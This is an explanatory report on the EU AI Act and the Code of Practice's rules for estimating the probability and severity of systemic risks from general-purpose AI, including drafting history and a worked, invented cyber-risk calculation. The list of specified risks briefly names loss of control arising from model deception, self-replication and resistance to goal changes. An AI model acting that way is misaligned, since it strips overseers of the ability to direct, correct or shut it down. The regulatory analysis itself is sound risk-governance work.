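# Estimating the probability and severity of systemic risks under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

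## The AI Act's duty and the Code of Practice

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Parliament and Council adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. Much of it concerns AI systems, the finished applications that people and businesses use. Chapter V concerns the general-purpose AI models underneath those applications. Companies that develop the most capable of these models have extra duties to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their models create.

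The method for assessing systemic risks comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, not from the AI Act itself. The Code is a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they meet the Act's requirements. A company that signs its safety and security chapter commits to estimating the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, and then deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

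### Which models the duty covers

Article 3(63) of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and that developers can build into many kinds of product. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model is likely to fall in this class if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

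Only a few of these models legally count as presenting systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines relative to the most advanced general-purpose models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The capabilities test changes as the field advances, since a model that matched the most advanced models in 2024 may be well behind them two years later.

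Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. This threshold is a hundred times the indicator for general-purpose models, and the Commission can change it as algorithms and hardware improve. A provider (the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market) has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the two weeks can start before training ends.

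The provider may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not if their models present systemic risk.

The threshold measures only how much computing went into a model, not how likely harm is or how bad it would be. It determines which providers have to assess that likelihood and severity.

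### What Article 55 requires, and what "risk" means in it

Article 55(1) puts four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level" and their sources. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. They must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

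Everything else here follows from the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The duty covers risks from developing the model as well as from selling and using it, so a provider can't consider only what paying customers might do. But the duty doesn't specify a method of assessment, and the Article doesn't use the word "probability".

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...". An assessment that covers only one of the two is therefore incomplete under the Act's definition. For example, a test showing that a model can help somebody write malicious software does not establish how often people would use it for this or how much damage would follow.

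The definition doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity. "Combination" might mean multiplication, which gives the expected harm. A 1% chance of 1,000 injuries and a certainty of 10 injuries would then be equal risks, since 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Many people would regard the first as worse because it could cause 100 times as many injuries, and Article 3(2) doesn't prevent a provider from giving it more weight.

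Systemic risk has its own definition in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which presumably excludes harms that much weaker models can cause just as easily. It must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and users that build on the model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) treats these as the essential characteristics of a systemic risk. It refers Signatories (providers that have signed the Code) to the two definitions, in Articles 3(2) and 3(65), if they are unsure how to read its lists of risks.

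### The Code and its legal force

Article 56 gives the AI Office the job of getting codes of practice drawn up and lists what they should cover. One item is the assessment and management of systemic risks, through measures that are proportionate to the risks and "take into consideration their severity and probability". The idea that providers should consider both therefore came from the legislators, not the drafters of the Code.

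Thirteen independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Act had called for codes by the start of May 2025, nine months after its entry into force, but the Commission did not publish the Code until 10 July. Providers therefore had about three weeks with the final text before their duties began to apply on 2 August. Two of the Code's three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is only for providers of models with systemic risk. It lists nine names, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje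 Schaake.

Signing the Code is voluntary. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission says that it and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The benefit to signatories is mostly convenience. When the Commission invited signatures in the summer of 2025, it promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and said they could expect more predictability and less paperwork.

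Samwald and colleagues write in the first of the chapter's objectives that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. In principle, a Signatory could therefore carry out every measure in the chapter and still be found not to have properly assessed its systemic risks. A harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, gives providers more protection. Under Article 55(2), a provider that complies with one enjoys a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty in question. Providers may rely on a code only until such a standard is published.

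The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, changed the procedure for assessing codes of practice. Under the original Article 56(6), the AI Office and the Board assessed whether a code was adequate, and the Commission could also approve it by implementing act, which would have given it "general validity within the Union". Under the replacement paragraph, the Commission assesses adequacy itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and can no longer grant general approval. The regulation left Article 55 unchanged, so Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code of practice. The Commission seems to treat a positive assessment as enough, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing lets providers rely on the Code once that assessment is in place.

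### Signatories and non-signatories

The duties in Article 55(1) bind a provider whether or not it signs the Code. A provider that doesn't sign, and has no harmonised standard to follow, must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's page for its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the documents that providers should send it, which for non-signatories include a report on how they intend to comply. Non-signatories don't promise to follow the Code's rules on estimates, but given Article 3(2), it is hard to see how they could claim to have assessed a systemic risk without forming some view of both its probability and its severity. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines if necessary, since 2 August 2026, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August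 2025.

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Meta is not listed. xAI is listed separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

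Probably far fewer than 22 companies have committed to the Safety and Security chapter. Article 56(7) allows providers whose models present no systemic risk to adhere to the Code only for the Article 53 duties. The Commission does not break its list down by chapter, but it describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers.

The list has also become shorter. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, on 1 August 2025. The Commission does not explain the difference and warns that some signatories may not appear on the list immediately.

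### From identifying a risk to reporting it

The first seven of the chapter's ten Commitments follow the order of the work. A Signatory first writes a Framework, a standing document on how it assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risks (Commitment 1). For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks and develops risk scenarios, which describe how a risk could turn into harm (Commitment 2). It analyses each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, modelling the pathways to harm and estimating the harm's probability and severity, and it keeps monitoring the model after release (Commitment 3). It decides whether the risks are acceptable, normally using risk tiers (Commitment 4). If they are not, it adds safety mitigations, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs (Commitment 5), or security mitigations against theft of the model (Commitment 6), and starts again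 from identification. It reports the results and its reasons for going ahead to the AI Office in a Model Report (Commitment 7). The last three Commitments cover who in the company is responsible for systemic risk, the reporting of serious incidents, and documentation.

A Signatory must complete the full round at least once before it places the model on the market, so the first estimate is always a forecast about a model the general public has not yet used. Between full rounds, the Signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as dates, stages of development or amounts of training computation. It must repeat the full round when it has reason to think its case that the risks are acceptable no longer holds. It must also repeat the round at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable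 one will replace it within a month.

### The four risks every Signatory must assess

Identification has an open part and a fixed part. In the open part, the Signatory compiles its own list of candidate risks from five broad types (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and determines which are systemic for its model. Samwald and colleagues give many examples to draw on, including major accidents, damage to democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. A Signatory might conclude that none of its candidates qualifies.

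The fixed part leaves no such room. Appendix 1.4 names four "specified systemic risks", and every Signatory must carry them into the analysis whatever its own search has turned up:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- Loss of control: humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The drafters mention deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals as possible origins.
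- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The entries for weapons and for cyber offence both cover "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact such actors could achieve. To estimate either effect, a Signatory must compare what these actors could do with the model to what they could do without it. The entry for loss of control contains no such comparison, because the danger there lies in the model's own behaviour.

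## What the Code says about estimating probability and severity

Measure 3.4 of the Safety and Security chapter requires a Signatory to estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk on its list, including the four that must be on every list. The measure consists of three short rules and a set of examples. It leaves much to the provider's judgement, and parts of the text are hard to reconcile with each other.

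### The text of Measure 3.4

The opening rule is that "Signatories will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk". It applies to each risk separately, so one overall verdict on the model wouldn't be enough. A Signatory that analyses the four specified risks and two others it has identified needs six estimates, each covering both probability and severity.

The next rule concerns methods and evidence. The methods must be "at least state-of-the-art", and the Signatory must take into account what it has learned from identifying its risks, analysing them and tracking serious incidents. This is a wide range of material:

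- the risk scenarios;
- background information that doesn't depend on the particular model, such as incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews;
- the results of model evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do;
- the pathways to harm that the Signatory has set out in its risk modelling;
- whatever monitoring has turned up since release;
- the harm and the chain of events in any serious incident, and data on near misses.

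The phrase "take into account" does not specify how much weight each item gets, but a Signatory would break the rule if it relied on benchmark scores alone or ignored a serious incident involving its own model. Under Commitment 3, the steps of the analysis may overlap and repeat, so a Signatory can do more testing if its first estimate is worrying.

The last rule is about presentation. A Signatory may use a risk score, a risk matrix (a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other), a probability distribution (a curve or table that shows how likely each level of harm is) or "other adequate formats". The estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or semi-quantitative, which means a scale of words or ranks whose levels correspond to numerical ranges. Samwald and colleagues give three examples:

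- a qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a qualitative matrix, such as "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high";
- a quantitative matrix, in the form "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage".

Two of the three examples contain no numbers, and the third has letters in place of numbers, so it doesn't show how wide a range may be. The Code gives no example of a semi-quantitative estimate or a probability distribution. The glossary doesn't define "adequate". One stated purpose of analysing a risk is to help the Signatory decide whether it is acceptable, so a format is presumably inadequate if nobody could use it for that decision, as with a probability range of 0 to 100%.

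### How the text changed between drafts

The final wording is the fourth version. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced the first draft on 14 November 2024. Under that draft, providers would have had to keep systemic risks below an "intolerable level", according to the law firm RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*. Another law firm's note, Akin's *EU AI Act in Action* (2024), mentions "systemic risk indicators and tiers of severity". DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* describes a taxonomy of risks for providers to interpret in light of the severity and probability of each.

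The full group of thirteen experts (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues) then wrote two more drafts, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025). The table compares their key phrases with the final text.

| Version | What to estimate | Numbers or words | Unacceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
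| *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Measures 8.2 and 4.2 | "the level of risk" | "quantitative as well as qualitative, as appropriate" | Each risk needs a tier "at which the level of risk would be considered unacceptable" |
| *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Measures II.4.1 and II.1.2 | "the level of systemic risk" | "in quantitative terms", "where possible and appropriate" | Each selected type of risk needs an "unacceptable systemic risk tier" |
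| Samwald and colleagues, final text, Measures 3.4 and 4.1 | "the probability and severity of harm" | "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative" | No such tier; at least one tier must lie above the model's current level |

The preference for numbers was strongest in the third draft. Signatories could use qualitative estimates only where quantitative ones were insufficient or inadequate for the risk. For the selected types of risk, they also had to use best efforts to produce "systemic risk indicators", quantitative metrics that would track a model's progress towards a risk tier and give early warning. One of the draft's sample results was a percentage chance that the model would cause losses of a stated amount in euros through a particular systemic risk.

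None of this is in the final Measure 3.4, and the final glossary has no entry for systemic risk indicators. The final Code does not require quantitative risk indicators, and even the third draft asked only for best efforts. That draft circulated widely, so its text is easy to mistake for the final Code.

The rules on unacceptable risk became looser at each stage. The second draft asked Signatories to define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, so that "unacceptable" would mean roughly the same for each company. One of its drafting principles mentioned a choice between mitigating a severe risk and having to "robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood" of it. That comes close to a limit on probability, although the draft gave no number for "extremely rare". In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the experts removed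 the common scale, explaining that it contradicted Signatories' flexibility to define tiers in different ways. The final text no longer requires Signatories to label any tier unacceptable.

The final text is, however, the only one of the last three versions whose rule on estimation names both probability and severity, which makes it the strictest in this respect. In the third draft, the wider commitment on risk analysis mentioned both, but the possible results of an estimate included "a compilation of model evaluation results and other information collected". A provider could therefore have submitted its test scores as an estimate. That would no longer be enough, because test scores alone give neither the probability of harm nor its severity.

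The AI Office's survey on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked respondents which key performance indicators they would add to each measure. The second draft contained many, such as the percentage of identified risks with a defined unacceptable tier (target: 100%). They measured the provider's diligence rather than the risk. The experts then deleted these indicators, in several cases because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a provider could hit the target without achieving its purpose. The experts explained their changes in notes attached to the second and third drafts.

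According to another note, stakeholders objected that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities, so the experts limited the forecasting duty to the capabilities of future models. The same objection applies to any estimate of the probability of harm. It may partly explain why the preference for numbers disappeared between March and July, but this is a guess, because the final Commitments have no explanatory notes.

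### Whether a single score is enough

A score such as "moderate" seems to conflict with the duty to estimate both probability and severity, since nobody can work out either from it. The two risks compared earlier, a 1% chance of 1,000 injuries and a certainty of 10, could both be "moderate", but a provider would want to make the first less damaging and the second less likely.

The opening rule of Measure 3.4 names both probability and severity, which would be pointless if a single overall judgement satisfied it. On a more lenient reading, a Signatory meets the Measure by reporting "moderate", since the drafters chose that word as an example. A company committee could then look through the test results and settle on "moderate" without discussing how likely the harm was or how bad it would be.

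It makes more sense to read the opening rule as covering what a Signatory must estimate, and the list of formats as covering how it may present the result. A Signatory may then report a single score, but its files must contain estimates of both probability and severity. Measure 10.1 supports this reading because it requires Signatories to keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment and give them to the AI Office on request. If the AI Office asked how a risk came to be rated "moderate", a Signatory that had never considered probability and severity separately would have no good answer.

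### Whether words can remain state of the art

The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best at a given time. Providers therefore can't lower the state-of-the-art standard by agreeing that a three-word scale is good enough, because their agreement would only determine what counts as best practice.

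The Code uses "at least state-of-the-art" for risk modelling and risk estimation but the softer term "appropriate" for risk scenarios and monitoring after release, and the difference looks deliberate. A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and best practice can be enough for that.

This creates a problem for qualitative estimates. If researchers developed a numerical method for estimating the probability of AI-enabled cyberattacks that clearly outperformed verbal judgement, it would be unclear whether a Signatory could still describe such attacks as "unlikely" instead of giving a number.

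The argument that Signatories may keep using qualitative estimates starts from the Code's text, which permits them without any condition or expiry date. Two of its three examples are qualitative, and it would be odd to list formats that Signatories would soon have to abandon. The drafting history also supports this reading, because the experts removed a rule in the March draft that favoured numbers "where possible and appropriate". Reading that rule into the words "state-of-the-art" would undo their decision.

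The argument for no is that the permission covers the form of an estimate, not its quality. Signatories have to use methods at the forefront, which changes over time. Once the methods at the forefront are numerical, a provider that only has a group of employees choose between "unlikely" and "likely" is using an outdated method, even if the Code permits that form of answer. On this view, the permission applies to fewer estimates as quantitative methods improve. This could happen sooner for cyberattacks, where incidents provide data, than for loss of control.

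The recitals, the statements of principle at the start of the chapter, give some support to both sides:

- Proportionality (recital c): the degree of scrutiny, and in particular the level of detail in documents and reports, should match the risk. This helps a provider that uses a simple scale for a minor risk, but not one that does so for a grave risk.
- Lifecycle management (recital a): appropriate measures will often require the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule the risk out. A crude method is therefore acceptable for showing that there is no risk, but perhaps not for showing that a real one is small.
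- Precaution (recital g): the principle matters most where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. The only consequence it draws concerns identifying risks, where Signatories should extrapolate current trends. By analogy, thin data would be a poor excuse for a low estimate. But that doesn't favour numbers, since a precise figure based on poor data can mislead people more than a vague word.
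- Purposive interpretation (recital i): Signatories should read every Measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. This favours the stricter reading, provided that the numerical method really does assess the risk better.

The two rules are compatible if one governs the method and the other the format, which is probably the best way to read them. A Signatory could keep writing "unlikely" indefinitely, but it would have to reach that estimate using a method at the forefront of the field. That method could still be qualitative for risks where nobody has found a better numerical one.

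The Code is less clear about who decides where the forefront is. For model evaluations, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set a test of whether most AI safety researchers would accept a method as among the best indicators. It would also have let the AI Office list methods that were not rigorous enough. The final definition includes neither the test nor the option of a list. A Signatory makes the first judgement itself, and must be able to justify its choice of method if the AI Office asks. Guidance from the AI Office could narrow the choice later, because under recital (i) Signatories also interpret the chapter in accordance with any such guidance.

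### What the Measure leaves open

Even a Signatory that chooses to report numbers has to decide what they refer to. Measure 3.4 leaves at least six things open.

- Time period: a 1% chance of harm each year becomes a chance of about 4.9% over five years, if the years are independent (1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049). The Code has two periods that a provider could borrow, the six months between Model Report updates and the 12 months that a Framework assessment looks ahead, but it requires neither for estimates.
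- Affected population: Article 55 concerns risks "at Union level". It isn't clear whether victims in Canada or India count if an attack also harms people in the EU.
- Unit of harm: the only unit in the examples is the euro. There is no guidance on how to compare money with deaths, or either of them with damage to an election.
- Total or marginal risk: a provider might count all the harm in which its model plays a part, or only the harm the model adds to what would exist without it. The Code's descriptions of the weapons and cyber risks suggest a comparison with a world without the model, while Measure 3.4 refers simply to "harm". The second draft linked the depth of evidence to how much risk a model "adds", and the third to how much it "presents". That may be a move away from marginal risk, or it may just be editing.
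- Uncertainty: a Signatory doesn't have to give a range or state its confidence. The contrast with Measure 1.1 is striking. There, Signatories forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and they must support the forecast with its "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". No equivalent phrase appears in Measure 3.4. Uncertainty comes in later, through the safety margin that a Signatory must include when it decides whether a risk is acceptable.
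- Several scenarios: one risk can have many scenarios, such as attacks on hospitals and attacks on a power grid. The Measure requires an estimate for the risk as a whole but has no rule for combining the scenarios, some of which may overlap.

These choices can affect an estimate more than the evidence does. One provider might estimate the marginal risk to people in the EU over a year, and another the total risk worldwide over five years. With identical test results, the second could report a probability many times higher, and both would comply with Measure 3.4. The AI Office would learn very little from comparing their figures unless both had stated what their estimates covered.

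### What the Model Report must contain

Measure 7.3 requires a Signatory to give these estimates to the AI Office in its Model Report. The Signatory must also describe the systemic risks from its model, justify that description, and explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. The report must include the results of the risk modelling, all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

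The AI Office therefore receives both the evidence and the conclusion, but the final text requires less explanation of the reasoning between them than the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did. Under that draft, Signatories would have had to explain their estimation process and justify every decision in it, in particular the choice between qualitative and quantitative estimates. The final text has only a general duty to include "any information relevant to understanding" the results. A Signatory might supply 50 pages of evaluation results and an estimate of "moderate" without explaining how it got from one to the other. The AI Office would then have to argue that the missing explanation is relevant, though it would have a good case.

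Measure 7.3 also requires the Signatory to compare the risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented" to the risks "with the model fully elicited". This comparison isn't in Measure 3.4. Elicitation is technical work to bring out the full range of what a model can do. The third draft's examples included fine-tuning the model (training it further), giving it tools or more computing power, and using a version without safeguards. Full elicitation therefore shows roughly what a determined and skilled user could get the model to do if there were no mitigations.

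The gap between the two results indicates how far the provider's case depends on its mitigations. If a risk is low even with the model fully elicited, it matters little whether somebody gets past the filters. But if the risk is low with mitigations and severe without them, the case depends on the filters working and on nobody stealing the model, since a thief can run it without the filters.

In both earlier drafts, the comparison was between the model with mitigations and the same model without them. The final version is more demanding, because switching off the filters doesn't reveal everything a model can do once somebody has put weeks of work into it. The change also makes the result harder to interpret, because the two sides now differ in both their safeguards and the effort that went into using the model, so the gap between them doesn't reflect the safeguards alone.

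Verbal scores cause difficulties here too. On a scale with only three levels, the mitigated model and the fully elicited model may both be rated "moderate", and the comparison would show no difference between them. A Signatory that wants to show that its mitigations work therefore has a practical reason to use a finer scale or numbers, though no rule requires it to.

For risk assessment, the Code's glossary defines "model" to include all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no mitigations and those in wide use. An estimate for a company's public chatbot alone would not cover the model if the company also runs an unfiltered version internally.

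The AI Office may not see a model's risk estimates until three weeks after the model is released. Signatories normally submit the Model Report by the time of release, but they can delay it by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith. In the meantime, they must supply an interim report with their reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the risk landscape, but it doesn't have to include the risk estimates.

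### Providers that have not signed

Measure 3.4 binds only Signatories. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs describe the chapter as "a way of complying" with the Act's duties on systemic risk. A company that hasn't signed can comply another way, and the Act alone determines whether it must estimate probability.

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a provider that has considered only severity has not assessed a risk. This is a strong reason to think that providers must estimate probability. The best counterargument is that a provider can assess a risk without estimating its probability. For example, it might show that its model can't help anybody build a weapon, or put in strong safeguards on the assumption that people will try to misuse the model, without asking how likely that is.

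Yet both approaches include a view about probability. The first provider claims that the chance of harm through its model is negligible. The second treats an attempt at misuse as certain, which is a cautious upper limit, but it still has to judge how often its safeguards will fail. So a non-signatory probably has to consider probability, but it can do so much more roughly than a Signatory can. Article 55 doesn't require it to use state-of-the-art estimation methods, estimate each of the four specified risks separately, or compare the mitigated model with the fully elicited one, though it must still satisfy the Commission that its own method is adequate.

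## Making an estimate with numbers

The Code doesn't specify a method for Signatories that want to express a risk estimate in numbers, but it requires the method they use to be "at least state-of-the-art". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on either the state of the art or best practice.

Still, most published attempts follow roughly the same procedure, which comes from probabilistic risk assessment. In this method, engineers break a possible disaster into a chain of smaller events, estimate how likely each one is and combine the results. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), the approach became prominent during the Apollo programme. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then applied it to nuclear power on a large scale in its 1975 Reactor Safety Study.

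### The procedure

To estimate the risk that people will misuse an AI model, a provider would work through these steps:

1. Choose a risk scenario that specifies who attacks whom, and how. "A cyberattack" is too vague to estimate, but "a criminal group encrypts a small company's files and demands a ransom" is specific enough.
2. Split the scenario into the steps an attacker must complete.
3. Give each step a baseline value, which is its probability or frequency without the model. Incident records are the usual source.
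4. Use model evaluations to judge how the model changes each value. Its uplift is how much it raises a person's chance of success at a task, compared with working without it.
5. Where data are missing, ask several experts for a range as well as a best guess.
6. Combine the values by multiplying them or, if many are uncertain, by computer simulation.
7. Report the result as a range, and state the period, the people affected and the level of harm it covers.

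A provider may have to go back and forth between these steps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that under the Code, the findings of risk modelling should inform the design of evaluations (CSET, 2025). For example, if attackers already complete one step of an attack 90% of the time, no model can improve their odds there by much, so the provider should spend its testing budget on a step where most attackers fail.

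Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier steps. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half complete each step only 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%. But the true chance of completing both steps is 41%, because the attackers who get past the first step are mostly skilled.

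AI models cause a similar problem, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified. Estimating the connections is laborious because five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. This is a good reason to keep the number of steps small.

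### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. A provider wants to know how much its model adds to the risk of serious cyberattacks on organisations in the EU over one year.

| | Without the model | With the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 5% | 8% | 3 percentage points |
| Successful attacks per year | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
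| Share of successes that cause EUR 1 billion or more in damage | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Expected attacks of that size per year | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

The model adds an expected 0.014 attacks of that size per year. For events this rare, the expected number is nearly equal to the chance of at least one, so the marginal risk is about 1.4% per year. The total risk with the model is about 2.4% per year.

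The provider could estimate each success rate by multiplying the probabilities of three steps. Without the model, attackers get into the network in 50% of attempts, take over important systems in 50% of those cases, and cause serious disruption in 20% of those takeovers, so 50% × 50% × 20% = 5% of attempts succeed. If the provider's evaluations and experts suggest that the model raises the chance of getting in to 80% and changes nothing else, the success rate becomes 80% × 50% × 20% = 8%.

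Some experts think the model helps less than this, and others think it helps more. At the low end, the model raises the chance of getting in only to 60%, so 6% of attempts succeed. At the high end, it raises the chance of getting in to 80% and the chance of causing disruption from 20% to 30%, so 12% succeed. The model then adds between 0.8 (30 × 6% − 1.0) and 2.6 (30 × 12% − 1.0) successes a year. The provider would report a best estimate of about 1.4% a year, with a range of about 0.8% to 2.6%.

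Of the 1.4 extra successes, 0.5 come from the additional attempts alone (10 × 5%), 0.6 from the higher success rate alone (20 × 3%), and 0.3 from the two combined (10 × 3%). A provider that considered only whether its model makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss more than half of the added risk.

The 1% is the hardest figure to defend. With one successful attack a year, an attack causing EUR 1 billion in damage would happen about once a century without the model, so the provider can't rely on counting past cases. It would have to extrapolate from smaller losses or ask experts. The threshold also doesn't distinguish a EUR 1 billion attack from a EUR 50 billion one, so a careful provider would repeat the calculation for higher amounts.

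Only one input varies here, so two extra calculations give the range. In practice, nearly every input is uncertain, so providers would use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from the range the experts gave, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

The shape of each range affects the average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a curve whose mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest possible. With 6%, 8% and 12%, the mean success rate is 8.3%, and the model adds an average of 1.5 successes instead of 1.4. The difference is small here, but it can be very large for damage, where the worst cases may be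 thousands of times worse than the typical one.

### Why a test score is not a probability of harm

To estimate the risk of cyberattacks, a provider needs to know how many people would try to carry one out with the model's help, what share of their attempts would succeed against defended targets, and how much damage they would do. A hacking test measures only the share of test tasks that the model solves. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of causing a cyberattack, or that an attacker using it has a 50% chance of success.

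METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives a typical threshold of this kind in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It suggests a risk tier for models that can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A model's score on this test does not depend on how many people try to misuse the model.

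Test conditions also differ from real ones. Jackson and colleagues point out that developers design most evaluations with simple, controlled conditions to make them reproducible and comparable, while real attackers face defenders who respond. They consider benchmarks most useful for showing whether a capability exists. Scores can also understate risk. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that a model with mediocre scores for general ability may still be willing and able to help with something dangerous.

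Murray and colleagues use test scores more defensibly. They rank the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty and ask experts how likely attackers would be to complete a given step of an attack if they had an AI that could solve a given task. Once a model has been tested, its score determines which of the experts' answers to use. One of their benchmarks, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking challenges and measures difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.

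This method makes the step from test results to real-world risk explicit, but that step still depends on judgement. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data link benchmark scores to the success of real attacks. Uplift studies, which compare participants who have the model with participants who don't, would provide better evidence. They are expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, a provider can't recruit a foreign intelligence service to attack a ministry with and without AI.

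### Nine risk models for cyberattacks

The paper by Murray and colleagues, from SaferAI and elsewhere, is also the most detailed attempt to apply the whole procedure to cyberattacks. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method. The team built nine risk models, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each estimates the expected yearly loss in US dollars by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The team split attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups hackers' methods under 14 "tactics", such as initial access and lateral movement.

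The baselines came from government agencies, police, security companies and the press, and one specialist reviewed each risk model. There is little data on what share of attempts succeed, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet.

To estimate the effect of AI, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. It had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the group and then make them again. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing other people's. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two.

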